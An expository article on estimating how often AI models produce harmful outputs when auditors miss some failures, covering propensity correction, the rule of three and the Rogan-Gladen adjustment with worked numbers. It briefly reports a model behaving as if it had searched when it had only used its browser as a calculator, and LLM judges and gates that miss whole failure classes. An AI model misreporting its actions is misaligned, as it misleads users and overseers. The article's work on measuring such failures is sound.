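# Estimating the true rate of harmful AI outputs from incomplete audit labels

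## What does an audit record show, and what does it leave out?

To estimate how often an AI model produces harmful outputs, a reviewer marks the outputs in a batch that meet a written definition of harm. The marks alone don't give the true rate, because reviewers miss some harmful outputs. Researchers in extreme classification, the branch of machine learning that assigns each item a few relevant labels out of thousands or millions, have a standard correction for missing labels, which is to divide each recorded positive by the probability that annotators would record it. Whether this correction works for rare harmful outputs depends on what an audit record contains.

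A harmful output, or failure, is one that meets the audit's written definition of harm, whether or not anyone noticed it. An auditor is any person or model that reviews outputs and can mark them as harmful. An LLM judge is a language model in this role. The recorded rate is the share of outputs that the auditors marked as harmful. The true rate, or prevalence, is the share of outputs in a stated population that are harmful.

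### Prevalence of what?

People often leave the population out, and a prevalence figure means little without it. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, measures prevalence daily, and Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define it as the share of one day's views that went to content violating a policy, as the policy stood on that day. If item j received C_j views, and Y_j is 1 for a violating item and 0 otherwise, then

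prevalence = Σ C_j Y_j / Σ C_j

so a violating image with a million views weighs a million times as much as one with a single view.

For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is a period of real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excludes temporary chats, employee and enterprise traffic, the API, the coding agent Codex, and every conversation with a file attached. A model that failed only when reading uploaded contracts would have a measured failure rate of zero in this sample.

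The rate also depends on the unit of counting. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in around 0.07% of the users active in a week but 0.01% of messages, a sevenfold difference. These figures count signals from users, not harmful outputs, but the choice of unit also affects failure rates.

A fixed prompt set is yet another population, and test builders usually fill it with hard cases on purpose. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a set built around cases that existing models handled badly, and warns that the set's error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Even ordinary prompts can give a different rate from production traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran OpenAI models on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat,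 a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and compared the results with recent production traffic. The WildChat rates were off by a factor of roughly three on average, and by far more in the categories closest to agentic work, where a model uses tools over many steps.

An audit record may also leave out most of the answers a model could give to a single prompt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get thousands of refusals and one harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The 74% is a share of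 requests, so it doesn't measure how often the model's answers were harmful.

Let Q(c) be the probability that prompt c yields a harmful output, and let w(c) be prompt c's share of traffic. The prevalence of harmful outputs in traffic is then Σ w(c) Q(c). Repeated sampling from one prompt measures a single Q(c), while a fixed prompt set averages Q(c) over chosen prompts, with weights that may be unrelated to w(c).

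When an audit states its population and samples it at random, the results can be scaled up to estimate a total. The Times (2026) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate drew 20,000 images at random from those that the chatbot Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. The Center identified 101 sexualized images of children, about 0.5% of the sample, and estimated that Grok produced more than 23,000 in that period. Scaling up this way is sound if the reviewers caught every such image in the sample and marked no others by mistake.

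### From prompt to record

That condition may well not hold, and it covers only some of the four steps a harmful output must pass before an audit counts it.

An audit can record a failure only if someone tries a prompt that triggers it. Williams and colleagues, who replay old conversations with a new model, give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has a little under a 10% chance of containing it. If the failure depends on a tool that did not exist when users wrote the old prompts, a larger simulation may not help either.

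Someone must then select the output for review, often favouring some kinds of output on purpose. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used LLM judges to review ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, because these were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. This is a sensible way to find failures, but the violation rate in those conversations differs from the rate across all traffic. User reports are also an uneven sample, since some people don't report violating content because they were looking for it. Dobi and colleagues found that the prevalence of violating content on Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

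An audit record includes a harm only if the reviewer notices it. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms and got code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained, so a reviewer who saw only the code might well have approved it. What the auditor can see also matters. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the models' reasoning from the judge, the error in their predictions for "concealed uncertainty" roughly tripled.

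The record also needs a place for what the reviewer noticed, or an entire class of failures can disappear from it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, together with its built-in LLM judge. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization. Human reviewers confirmed 30 recurring problems, and the judge had no category for half of them, such as losing track of the cart or ignoring an allergy. It still wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs in 220 test conversations. Of these, 114 described trouble with the cart or order confirmation, and the judge scored 113 of those under brand voice. The system's pass-or-fail gate did not use the scores. It reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded checks, and it failed none of the 220 conversations.

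New kinds of failure pose the same difficulty. GPT-5.1 introduced what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. No list of categories written before that model included it. Williams and colleagues therefore search the simulated outputs for unfamiliar misbehaviour first, add what they find to the list, and only then estimate rates. They report that this step would have caught calculator hacking before release, but this is a single, fairly common behaviour, and the check was made in hindsight.

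Selection consists of trying the prompt and drawing the output, while recording consists of noticing the harm and having a place to record it. The two need different remedies. Auditors can largely address selection through design. If they draw outputs from a stated population at random, or with unequal but known probabilities, they can account for how the sample was drawn. Red-team testing, in which people hunt for prompts that cause failures, gives up that control. A bigger sample does not improve recording, because the same reviewers given ten times as many outputs will produce about ten times as many records, with the same share missing.

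Williams and colleagues draw much the same distinction when they say that a sample-size problem and an auditing problem remain even with representative traffic. Their main evidence bears mostly on selection. The correlation of 0.91 between predicted and realized rates on a logarithmic scale is impressive, but the same graders produced both sets of rates using the same instructions. If a grader missed some kind of failure nine times in ten, the predicted and realized rates for that failure would both be too low, and the forecast would still look good.

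### Why an unmarked output is not a negative label

Even if the draw was random and the reviewers have finished, an output without a mark may still be harmful. Bekker and Davis (2020) point out in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that an unmarked item may be truly negative or may be a positive that nobody marked. For example, medical records list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but many people with diabetes have no diagnosis.

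Data of this kind are positive-unlabelled, meaning that some positives are marked and everything else, positive or negative, is unmarked. An audit file with 30 flagged answers and 9,970 unflagged ones is an example, unless someone has certified the unflagged answers as harmless. The marked class can also be the safe one. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) start from a few agent runs verified as safe and treat a safety monitor's alarms as unlabelled.

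In extreme classification, labels go missing because there are too many to check. Wikipedia has about 500,000 categories, and nobody has ever checked an article against all of them. Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues calculate in *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification* (2022) that checking a single article would take almost six days at one second per category. In *Extreme Multi-label Loss Functions for Recommendation, Tagging, Ranking & Other Missing Label Applications* (2016), Jain, Prabhu and Varma cite the article on the *Divine Comedy*, which had 15 labels but lacked "Dante Alighieri". Treating that missing label as a "no" would penalize a program for correctly suggesting the poem's author.

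Schultheis and colleagues call the labelling error in Wikipedia's categories "strongly one-sided" because a human editor has checked each category that an article carries. One-sided error means that the labels present are correct but some labels may be missing. In an audit, every flagged output is harmful, and so are some unflagged ones. The parallel is imperfect because Wikipedia editors mostly miss categories that they never considered, whereas an auditor may read all of a harmful output and still see nothing wrong.

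The recording propensity puts a number on this. Write y = 1 for a harmful output, s = 1 for a recorded one, and x for the features that the analyst can see, such as topic or language. The propensity, for an output already drawn for review, is

e(x) = Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x)

and its average over all harmful outputs is the overall chance that auditors record a failure. Sensitivity and recall are other names for the same quantity. If reviewers mark 3 of 10 harmful outputs that a colleague has planted in their queue, the estimated propensity is 0.3. It combines both recording steps: a reviewer who notices half of the failures of some kind, but has a fitting category for only one in ten of those, records them with probability 0.05.

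Specificity is the probability that a harmless output stays unmarked, Pr(s = 0 | y = 0). Reviewers who leave 998 of 1,000 harmless outputs unmarked have a specificity of 0.998. The term's meaning depends on which class a paper counts as positive. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use "sensitivity" for a judge's chance of accepting a correct answer, so their "specificity" is the chance of catching a bad answer.

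One-sided error means a specificity of exactly 1, which is a demanding condition when harms are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of views are violating, a labeller that wrongly marks just 0.1% of harmless items will produce about as many false marks as true ones. An audit can get closer to one-sided error by having a second person check every mark. This is practical because there are few marks, but checking every blank would take much more work.

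How an analyst can use the marks depends on what determines the propensity, and there are three standard possibilities. Under *selected completely at random*, every harmful output has the same propensity, as it would if a software fault deleted three in four marks regardless of content. Under *selected at random*, the propensity depends only on features the analyst can see. For example, reviewers might catch more harmful outputs in English than in Finnish, and the log gives the language of each output. Under *failure-dependent recording*, the propensity depends on hidden properties of the failure, such as its kind or subtlety. For example, a reviewer may mark an answer that urges an overdose but miss one that misplaces a decimal point in a dose, even though both are English answers about medicines and have the same features in the log.

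Kumar and Lambert (2023), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, use "selected not at random" for a propensity that varies with an item's recorded attributes, which Bekker and Davis would call selected at random. Kumar and Lambert give the example of doctors being more likely to diagnose severe cases. This is selected at random in Bekker and Davis's sense if the file records severity for every patient, diagnosed or not. If the file contains neither severity nor a proxy for it, the recording is failure-dependent.

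### A running example

The following sections use one set of invented numbers. An audit draws 100,000 outputs at random from a stated population, so there is no selection bias. Of these, 200 are harmful, a prevalence of 0.2%. Eighty of the harmful outputs are overt failures, like the overdose advice, and 120 are subtle, like the misplaced decimal point. Auditors record an overt failure with probability 0.5 and a subtle one with probability 0.05, and they never mark a harmless output as harmful.

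| Kind of output | Number | Recording propensity | Expected records | Expected unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt failure | 80 | 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| Subtle failure | 120 | 0.05 | 6 | 114 |
| Harmless | 99,800 | – | 0 | 99,800 |
| Total | 100,000 | – | 46 | 99,954 |

The average propensity is 46/200 = 0.23. If auditors catch or miss each failure independently, chance would move the number of records in any one audit by about five in either direction. The expected recorded rate is 0.046%, less than a quarter of the prevalence. The record also overrepresents overt failures, which make up 40 of the 46 records (about 87%) but only 40% of all failures. Weighting each record by the inverse of its propensity would recover the total of 200, but the analyst doesn't have the propensities, only 46 marks and 99,954 blanks.

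## How does propensity correction turn recorded failures into an estimated rate?

Suppose the analyst in the running example learns that these auditors record a harmful output with probability 0.23 on average. Dividing the 46 records by 0.23 gives 200, the correct number of harmful outputs. The theorem behind this division shows what has to hold before anyone can trust the result. Similar algebra gives the margin of error.

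### Scoring programs against incomplete labels

The theorem comes from *Extreme Multi-label Loss Functions*, by Jain, Prabhu and Varma. They wanted to score programs that suggest labels, such as categories for a Wikipedia article, when the list of correct labels is incomplete, not to estimate a rate. A loss function computes a penalty from a program's predictions and the correct labels. A gain is a loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better. One common gain is precision at k, the share of a program's top k suggestions that are correct, which comes out too low when labels are missing.

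Propensity correction gives each suggestion that matches a recorded label 1/propensity points instead of one. Suppose a program suggests five categories and the editors recorded three of them, with propensities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Ordinary precision is 3/5, or 0.6. The propensity-scored version is (1/0.9 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.2)/5, or about 1.62, which is impossible for a share of five suggestions. This can happen because the guarantee applies to the average over many articles, not to a single score. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that these gains can exceed 1, and make them easier to interpret by dividing each by the gain a program would get for predicting exactly the recorded labels.

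That guarantee is their Theorem 4.1, which covers any loss that is a sum over only the labels that truly apply. As before, let y = 1 if a label truly applies, s = 1 if someone recorded it, and e be its propensity. Let a be the loss that the label contributes if it applies, given the program's prediction. The true loss for an item is the sum of a·y over all labels, and the propensity-scored loss is the sum of a·s/e. By the theorem, these two losses have the same expected value.

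The proof is short. By the law of total probability,

Pr(s = 1) = Pr(s = 1 | y = 1) Pr(y = 1) + Pr(s = 1 | y = 0) Pr(y = 0)

With one-sided error, nobody records a label that doesn't apply, so the last term is zero and Pr(s = 1) = e · Pr(y = 1). The expected value of a·s/e is then a · Pr(y = 1), which is also the expected value of a·y. Summing these expectations over the labels completes the proof. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Extreme Classification With Missing Labels* (Schultheis, Qaraei and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same step and extends the correction to every loss that is a sum over labels, including losses that also penalize wrong suggestions.

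Expected values add even when the labels depend on one another, so annotators don't have to miss labels independently or equally often. The method assumes that they don't add false labels. Jain and colleagues call this assumption mild because Wikipedia's editors aren't malicious, and they suggest hiring annotators to remove false labels if it doesn't hold.

Knowing the propensities is a much bigger requirement. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (Schultheis and Babbar, 2021) points out that the theorem needs a propensity for every combination of item and label. The model that Jain and colleagues offer for estimating propensities from label frequencies gives only one number per label, and they say that propensities are "generally unknown".

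Their test of the theorem avoids this difficulty. They treated the labels in EUR-Lex, a collection of European Union legal documents, as complete, then deleted between 32% and 86% of them according to propensity curves they had chosen. The propensity-scored measure of ranking quality was unbiased, as expected, since they already knew the propensities. This confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show that anyone would know the propensities of real annotators.

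In another experiment on the same data, a program trained with the wrong propensities could still outperform one trained without any. That is encouraging for people who build recommendation systems, but it would be a mistake to apply this result to audits.

A comparison between programs depends on relative weights, so if every propensity is twice its true value, every program's score halves and the ranking stays the same. The same error also halves a prevalence estimate, which has to be correct in absolute terms. An analyst who used 0.46 instead of 0.23 would estimate 100 failures from the 46 records instead of 200.

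### From a penalty to a prevalence

To get from scores to rates, take the Hamming loss, which charges one point for every label that a program gets wrong in either direction. If ŷ is the prediction, 0 or 1, the loss on one label is (y − ŷ)². Since y is also 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the loss expands to y(1 − 2ŷ) + ŷ². The true label now appears only once, so s/e can take its place without changing the expected value. The result is the unbiased Hamming loss of Theorem 4.4 in Jain and colleagues:

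s(1 − 2ŷ)/e + ŷ²

An audit has a single label, "harmful". Imagine a useless program that predicts "harmless" for every output. It is wrong on exactly the harmful ones, so its expected Hamming loss equals the prevalence. Setting ŷ = 0 in the formula leaves s/e, and averaging over n outputs gives the estimator:

estimated prevalence = (1/n) Σ s_i / e_i

If every harmful output has the same propensity e, the estimated rate of harmful outputs is the recorded rate s divided by e. A program that always predicts "harmful" gives the same estimate, because its corrected loss is 1 − s/e, the estimated share of harmless outputs.

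If each blank contributes g₀ to the average and each mark contributes g₁, the expected contribution at prevalence θ is g₀ + (g₁ − g₀)eθ. This equals θ for every possible prevalence only if g₀ = 0 and g₁ = 1/e, so no other weighting of this kind is unbiased. Blanks therefore affect the estimate only through the count n. Schultheis and Babbar prove a general version for loss functions and conclude that no other unbiased estimate has a lower variance.

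Propensity correction uses an estimator from survey statistics that Horvitz and Thompson proposed in 1952. It estimates a population total by dividing each sampled unit's value by its inclusion probability, the chance that the unit ends up in the sample, and adding up the results, as described in the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling*. If a survey visits one in ten small shops, for example, each shop it visits counts as ten. In an audit, the population is the harmful outputs, the sample is the ones that auditors recorded, and the inclusion probability is the propensity. At a propensity of 0.23, each record stands for itself and about 3.3 unrecorded failures.

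A survey designer chooses the sampling probabilities, but no one sets an auditor's chance of noticing a misplaced decimal point. If an audit deliberately samples some outputs more often than others, a failure's chance of being recorded is its chance of being sampled multiplied by its chance of being noticed once sampled. A failure with a 1 in 50 chance of being sampled and a 1 in 2 chance of being noticed has a 1 in 100 chance of being recorded, so it counts as 100 failures.

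In the running example, an analyst who knew the propensity of each kind of failure would calculate 40/0.5 + 6/0.05 = 80 + 120 = 200. Dividing the 46 recorded failures by the single figure of 0.23 gives the same total, because 0.23 is the average propensity over all 200 failures, including the 154 that nobody recorded. The average over only the recorded failures is about 0.44, because 40 of them have a propensity of 0.5, and dividing by that figure would give only 104.

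### How far chance can move the estimate

A mark is a yes-or-no event with probability eθ, so s/e has variance eθ(1 − eθ)/e². For n independent outputs, the variance of the estimated prevalence is

θ(1 − eθ)/(n e) = θ(1 − θ)/n + θ(1 − e)/(n e)

On the right-hand side, θ(1 − θ)/n is the variance that perfect reviewers would have, and the rest is the price of missing failures. When failures are rare, eθ is close to zero, and the standard error divided by the prevalence is about

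1/√(n e θ)

Since n e θ is the expected number of recorded failures, the estimate's precision depends on how many failures the auditors record. The number of harmless outputs they read has almost no effect.

With 46 expected records, the relative standard error is 1/√46, or about 15%, which is 29 failures on an estimate of 200. If perfect reviewers read the same outputs, the standard error would be about 14 failures. Schultheis and Babbar derive the same pattern for loss functions, whose variance grows in proportion to 1/e at low propensities. Their estimate of recall, which needs a more complicated correction, varied so much that it was unusable when many labels were missing.

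The rarer harmful outputs are, the more outputs a precise estimate requires. A relative standard error of 10% requires 100 recorded failures, which means about 217,000 outputs at the example's prevalence and propensity. If only one output in 100,000 were harmful, it would require about 43 million outputs at the same propensity.

The usual interval of two standard errors runs from about 142 to 258. Counts this small have a slightly lopsided distribution, so an exact interval is better. The exact interval for 46 records runs from about 34 to 61, and dividing by 0.23 gives 146 to 267.

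Weighting overt and subtle failures by their separate propensities can make the estimate noisier. Each extra overt record adds 2 to the estimated total, and each extra subtle record adds 20. The standard error rises from 29 to about 51, and the subtle records account for 94% of the variance, although the audit expects only six of them. Dividing all records by 0.23 avoids this noise because that figure already assumes that 60% of failures are subtle. If there were instead 120 overt failures and 80 subtle ones, the audit would expect 64 records, and dividing by 0.23 would give 278 instead of 200, a bias that the standard error does not measure.

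All these figures also assume that auditors catch or miss failures independently. Theorem 4.1 doesn't need this assumption, but the variance calculation does. If one faulty template produced 50 of the harmful outputs, a reviewer might record all or none of them, depending on whether they spotted the pattern, and the true standard error would be larger.

Jain and colleagues have a guarantee of their own, Theorem 4.3, which holds for any sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss over N independent items lies within

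ρ L̄ √(log(2/δ)/(2N))

of its expected value. Here ρ is the largest propensity-weighted loss that one label can contribute, and L̄ reflects how many labels can be correct for one item. In extreme classification this is good news, because the margin depends on the handful of labels that fit an article and not on the hundreds of thousands that exist.

The bound is far too loose to use for a rare failure. An audit has one label, so L̄ is 1 and ρ is 1/e. With 100,000 outputs, a propensity of 0.23 and 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.9 percentage points, or 1,900 outputs per 100,000, when the true figure is 200. Two standard errors give a margin of 58 per 100,000, and shrinking the bound to that size would take about 100 million outputs. The bound is this wide because it has to hold at any prevalence, even if half of the outputs are harmful.

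### When the audit records nothing

When auditors record no failures, the estimated rate is zero whatever the propensity, so auditors who catch 90% of failures and auditors who catch 1% get the same estimate. But recording no failures is very weak evidence of a low failure rate if the auditors catch only 1% of them.

In small audits, the estimate is often far from the true rate. If the running example had only 1,000 outputs, with two harmful on average, the expected number of recorded failures would be 0.46. About 63% of such audits would record none and estimate a prevalence of zero. A single recorded failure would give an estimate of 1/0.23, or 4.3 failures per 1,000, which is 435 per 100,000. The estimator is still unbiased, but an audit of this size can only produce an estimate of 0, 435, or higher, and never one near the true average of 200 per 100,000.

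When an audit records no failures, an upper limit is more useful than an estimate. If the recorded rate is r, the chance that n outputs in a row go unmarked is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−nr), which drops to 5% when nr is about 3. An audit of n outputs with no recorded failures therefore rules out recorded rates above 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit the rule to Hanley and recommend it to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

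The rule limits the recorded rate, which is e times the prevalence. The limit on the prevalence itself is therefore

3/(n e)

If 100,000 outputs have no recorded failures and the propensity e is 0.23, the upper limit 3/(n e) is 13 failures per 100,000 outputs, compared with 3 under the plain rule, 3/n. If the auditors catch only 5% of failures, the limit is 60 per 100,000. If the propensity is completely unknown, the formula gives no limit, because 3/(n e) grows without bound as e approaches zero.

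*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of treatments, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no events, and gives 3/n as the upper limit on the event rate. Dividing that limit by e corrects it for incomplete detection. *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, the protocol for a survey of coronavirus infections in England, makes this correction. It assumes that home swab tests detect 65% of infections and give no false positives, and calculates that 476 negative tests in an area would exclude a prevalence above 1.2%. The formula above gives just under 1%. The protocol's higher figure fits a stricter convention, which allows a 2.5% chance of missing every infection instead of 5%.

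Since n and e appear only as a product, doubling the auditors' propensity tightens the limit as much as doubling the number of outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers the case where n is capped. For any cap, there is a harm rate below which finding zero harms isn't informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The paper concludes that only better detection can then make a zero result informative about such a rare harm. One of its examples is a stricter judge that also flags borderline answers. This raises the count, but an audit with a fixed definition of harm benefits only if the borderline answers meet that definition; otherwise the extra flags are false records.

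Propensity correction cannot work when the propensity is zero. Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering agent whose automatic gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate was not connected to the quality scores, so it would not have flagged these defects in any number of conversations. The absence of flags is therefore compatible with any defect rate, and the rule of three cannot be used to put the rate below 3%.

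### When some records are false

If the auditors also mark 0.1% of the 99,800 harmless outputs as harmful, they add about 100 false records, and the expected total rises from 46 to 146. Dividing by 0.23 gives 634, more than three times the true figure of 200, because the correction multiplies false records by 4.3 along with genuine ones. In this case the uncorrected total of 146 is closer to the true figure, because the false records happen to make up for most of the misses.

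Let f be the probability that auditors mark a harmless output, which is 1 minus the specificity. The expected value of the one-sided estimate is then

θ + f(1 − θ)/e

When failures are rare, the error is about f/e, which is 435 per 100,000 in the example. It doesn't shrink as failures get rarer, so a model that never produced a harmful output would still get an estimated rate of 435 per 100,000.

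A missed failure and a false mark thus have very different consequences when harm is rare. *The First Positive* (2022) describes a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. Raising the test's false positive rate from zero to one in 13,000 reduces the share of positive results that are genuine from 100% to 4.9%. Also lowering its sensitivity from 100% to 90% reduces that share only slightly further, to 4.5%.

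Test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items can hide this. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service, therefore recalculates the share of correct flags at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. Where the service made no false flags in the test, the simple calculation gives 100% at any prevalence, so the audit uses the upper confidence limit for the false-positive rate instead. This is prudent because finding no false flags among a limited number of harmless texts doesn't show that the rate is zero.

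The standard repair comes from medical screening. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave an adjustment. It follows from the same law of total probability as Theorem 4.1, without setting the last term to zero. The recorded rate r is

r = eθ + f(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

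θ = (r − f)/(e − f) = (r + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, r is 0.001458, f is 0.001 and e is 0.23. The formula gives 0.000458/0.229 = 0.002, or 200 per 100,000. If specificity is 1, f is zero and the formula becomes r/e. Propensity correction with a single propensity is therefore the Rogan-Gladen formula for auditors who never make a false mark.

The correction removes false records only on average, so the noise they add remains. When sensitivity and specificity are known, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance as r(1 − r)/(n(e − f)²). In the example, this noise raises the standard error from 29 to about 53, even though the analyst knows both error rates exactly.

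The correction can raise or lower the raw rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of human and AI reviews of scientific papers, used an LLM judge with an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8% to decide whether two review comments made the same criticism. The correction mattered most for pairs of reviewers with raw rates of around 5% to 8%, and changed rates of around 20% by less than a percentage point. With these error rates, the formula lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2.1%, while at 20% the misses and false matches almost exactly cancel. A raw rate below 3.2% would become negative.

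The formula gives a negative prevalence, which is impossible, whenever the auditors make fewer marks than expected from f alone. Edwards and colleagues treat this as a sign that the assumed sensitivity and specificity don't fit the data, but it can also happen by chance. With the example's error rates, an audit of 10,000 outputs would produce about 15 marks on average, 10 of them false, and roughly one such audit in twelve would give a negative estimate. The formula can't be used when e equals f, because the auditors then mark harmful and harmless outputs equally often, and their marks provide no information about prevalence.

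Even moderate rates can depend heavily on the specificity. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. The specificity came from a separate study in which one of 32 uninfected people tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Without that one false positive, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%.

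Rogan and Gladen's confidence interval allows for uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity, but it relies on a normal approximation and is known to perform poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. The exact intervals in that comparison treat sensitivity and specificity as known. For LLM judges, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that using human labels to correct the judge's average error directly gives a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan-Gladen formula.

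Checking every marked output a second time avoids most of this problem. In the example, the checker would review 146 outputs. If the checker rejects the 100 false records, dividing the remaining 46 by 0.23 is valid again. The propensity must then cover the whole process, including the check. If the checker also rejects one in ten genuine records, the propensity falls to 0.207, and an analyst who still divided by 0.23 would get 180 instead of 200.

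## Can a label's propensity be read from how often the label appears?

Every correction so far needs a propensity, such as 0.23, and an audit file doesn't contain one. Researchers in extreme classification usually calculate propensities with a formula based on how many times annotators recorded the label. If the formula worked for audits, an analyst could estimate the true rate from 46 records without anyone reviewing the outputs again.

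### The formula and its default settings

Jain and colleagues proposed the formula alongside their theorem on unbiased losses. If annotators recorded a label on N_l of the N items in a dataset, its propensity is

p = 1 / (1 + C (N_l + B)^(−A)), where C = (ln N − 1)(B + 1)^A

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and A and B are constants for the dataset. The propensity rises with the recorded count and levels off towards 1, so under this formula common labels are nearly complete and rare ones are mostly missing. This is plausible for Wikipedia, because editors are less likely to know about obscure categories and can't assign a category they don't know about.

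To choose A and B, Jain and colleagues needed labels whose true count they could work out independently. For Wikipedia, they used the category hierarchy and assumed that an article in one category also belongs in every category above it. Only 10 articles carried the label "14th century in Italy", while 45 carried a narrower label, such as "1300 in Italy". That gives a propensity of 10/(10 + 45), or about 0.18. They repeated this for every label with more than four labels beneath it, put labels of similar frequency into groups of 20, and fitted the curve to the group averages. The fit gave A = 0.5 and B = 0.4.

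Their second dataset came from Amazon, where the task is to predict which products shoppers will buy with a given product. An item's recorded count is the number of products that shoppers bought it with. For the true count, Jain and colleagues treated products that shoppers view together as substitutes. For example, if someone bought a memory card with one camera, the card could also have gone with other cameras that shoppers viewed alongside that one. This gave A = 0.6 and B = 2.6.

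Most datasets have no such side information, so Jain and colleagues recommended the averages of the two fits, A = 0.55 and B = 1.5. Other researchers adopted these as defaults. Wydmuch, Babbar and colleagues acknowledge in *Propensity-scored Probabilistic Label Trees* (2021) that the true propensities of their benchmark datasets are unknown, and use the defaults for three of the six. One of the three is Wiki10, for which Jain and colleagues had reported a B of 0.1.

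### What the formula gives for the running example

With 46 records in 100,000 outputs, the default settings give C = 10.51 × 2.5^0.55, or about 17.4. Multiplying this by 47.5^(−0.55) (about 0.12) gives 2.08. The propensity is therefore 1/(1 + 2.08), or about 0.32, and the estimated number of failures is 46 × 3.08, or about 142.

The true figures are 0.23 and 200, so 142 is much closer than the raw count of 46. But this is luck, because the formula contains no information about the auditors. It would give 142 whether they had caught all of 46 failures or 1% of 4,600.

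Schultheis and colleagues found a simple way to expose the problem, which is to copy the dataset. Ten copies of the same audit contain 460 records in a million outputs. Nobody has become any better at noticing failures, but the formula now gives a propensity of 0.58 and an estimate of 79 failures per 100,000. As the copies multiply, the propensity tends to 1 and the correction disappears. The same thing happens if the auditors review more outputs from the same population:

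| Outputs reviewed | Expected records | Propensity from the formula | Estimated failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 0.17 | 277 |
| 100,000 | 46 | 0.32 | 142 |
| 1,000,000 | 460 | 0.58 | 79 |
| 10,000,000 | 4,600 | 0.81 | 57 |
| True values | – | 0.23 | 200 |

An audit of about 30,000 outputs would come close to the true rate by coincidence. Reviewing more outputs than that makes the estimate worse, moving it toward the uncorrected rate of 46 per 100,000. Schultheis and colleagues conclude that A and B can't describe an underlying labelling process, because their values would have to change with the amount of data. This also undermines reusing them from one dataset to another.

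The estimate also depends on how finely the audit divides its categories. If the form has separate boxes for overt and subtle failures, the formula estimates 130 overt failures from 40 records and 40 subtle failures from 6 records. The real numbers are 80 and 120. The estimated total of 170 happens to be closer to the true total of 200 than the earlier estimate of 142 was, but the estimates for both categories are badly wrong.

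In the extreme case, each record has its own category, so N_l is 1. The factor (1 + B)^(−A) then cancels the (B + 1)^A in C, and the propensity is exactly 1/ln N whatever A and B are. For 100,000 outputs this is 0.087, so 46 categories with one record each would give an estimate of 530 failures. If A is positive, this is the lowest propensity the formula can produce for a category with at least one record. The subtle failures have a propensity of 0.05, so no such settings could produce the correct value.

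### Why the fitted curve doesn't carry over

The category hierarchy reveals only some of the gaps in Wikipedia's labels. A poster by Schultheis and colleagues about their critique gives the example of the Alan Turing article, which had 55 categories after more than 8,000 revisions but still lacked "Suicides by poisoning" and "Enigma machine". The hierarchy can reveal the first gap, because the article was already in the narrower category "Suicides by cyanide poisoning", but it probably can't reveal the second. When gaps like this are missed, the estimate of how many articles a label applies to is too low and the estimated propensity is too high, so the fitted values are at best upper bounds.

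When Schultheis and colleagues tried to reproduce the Wikipedia fit, only around 40,000 of the 500,000 labels had enough narrower labels beneath them to qualify. Around 300,000 had none, so the method could never count them as missing. The results also depended heavily on how they prepared the data, and they couldn't tell where the side information for Amazon had come from. They add that if side information can identify the missing labels, researchers could simply fill those labels in.

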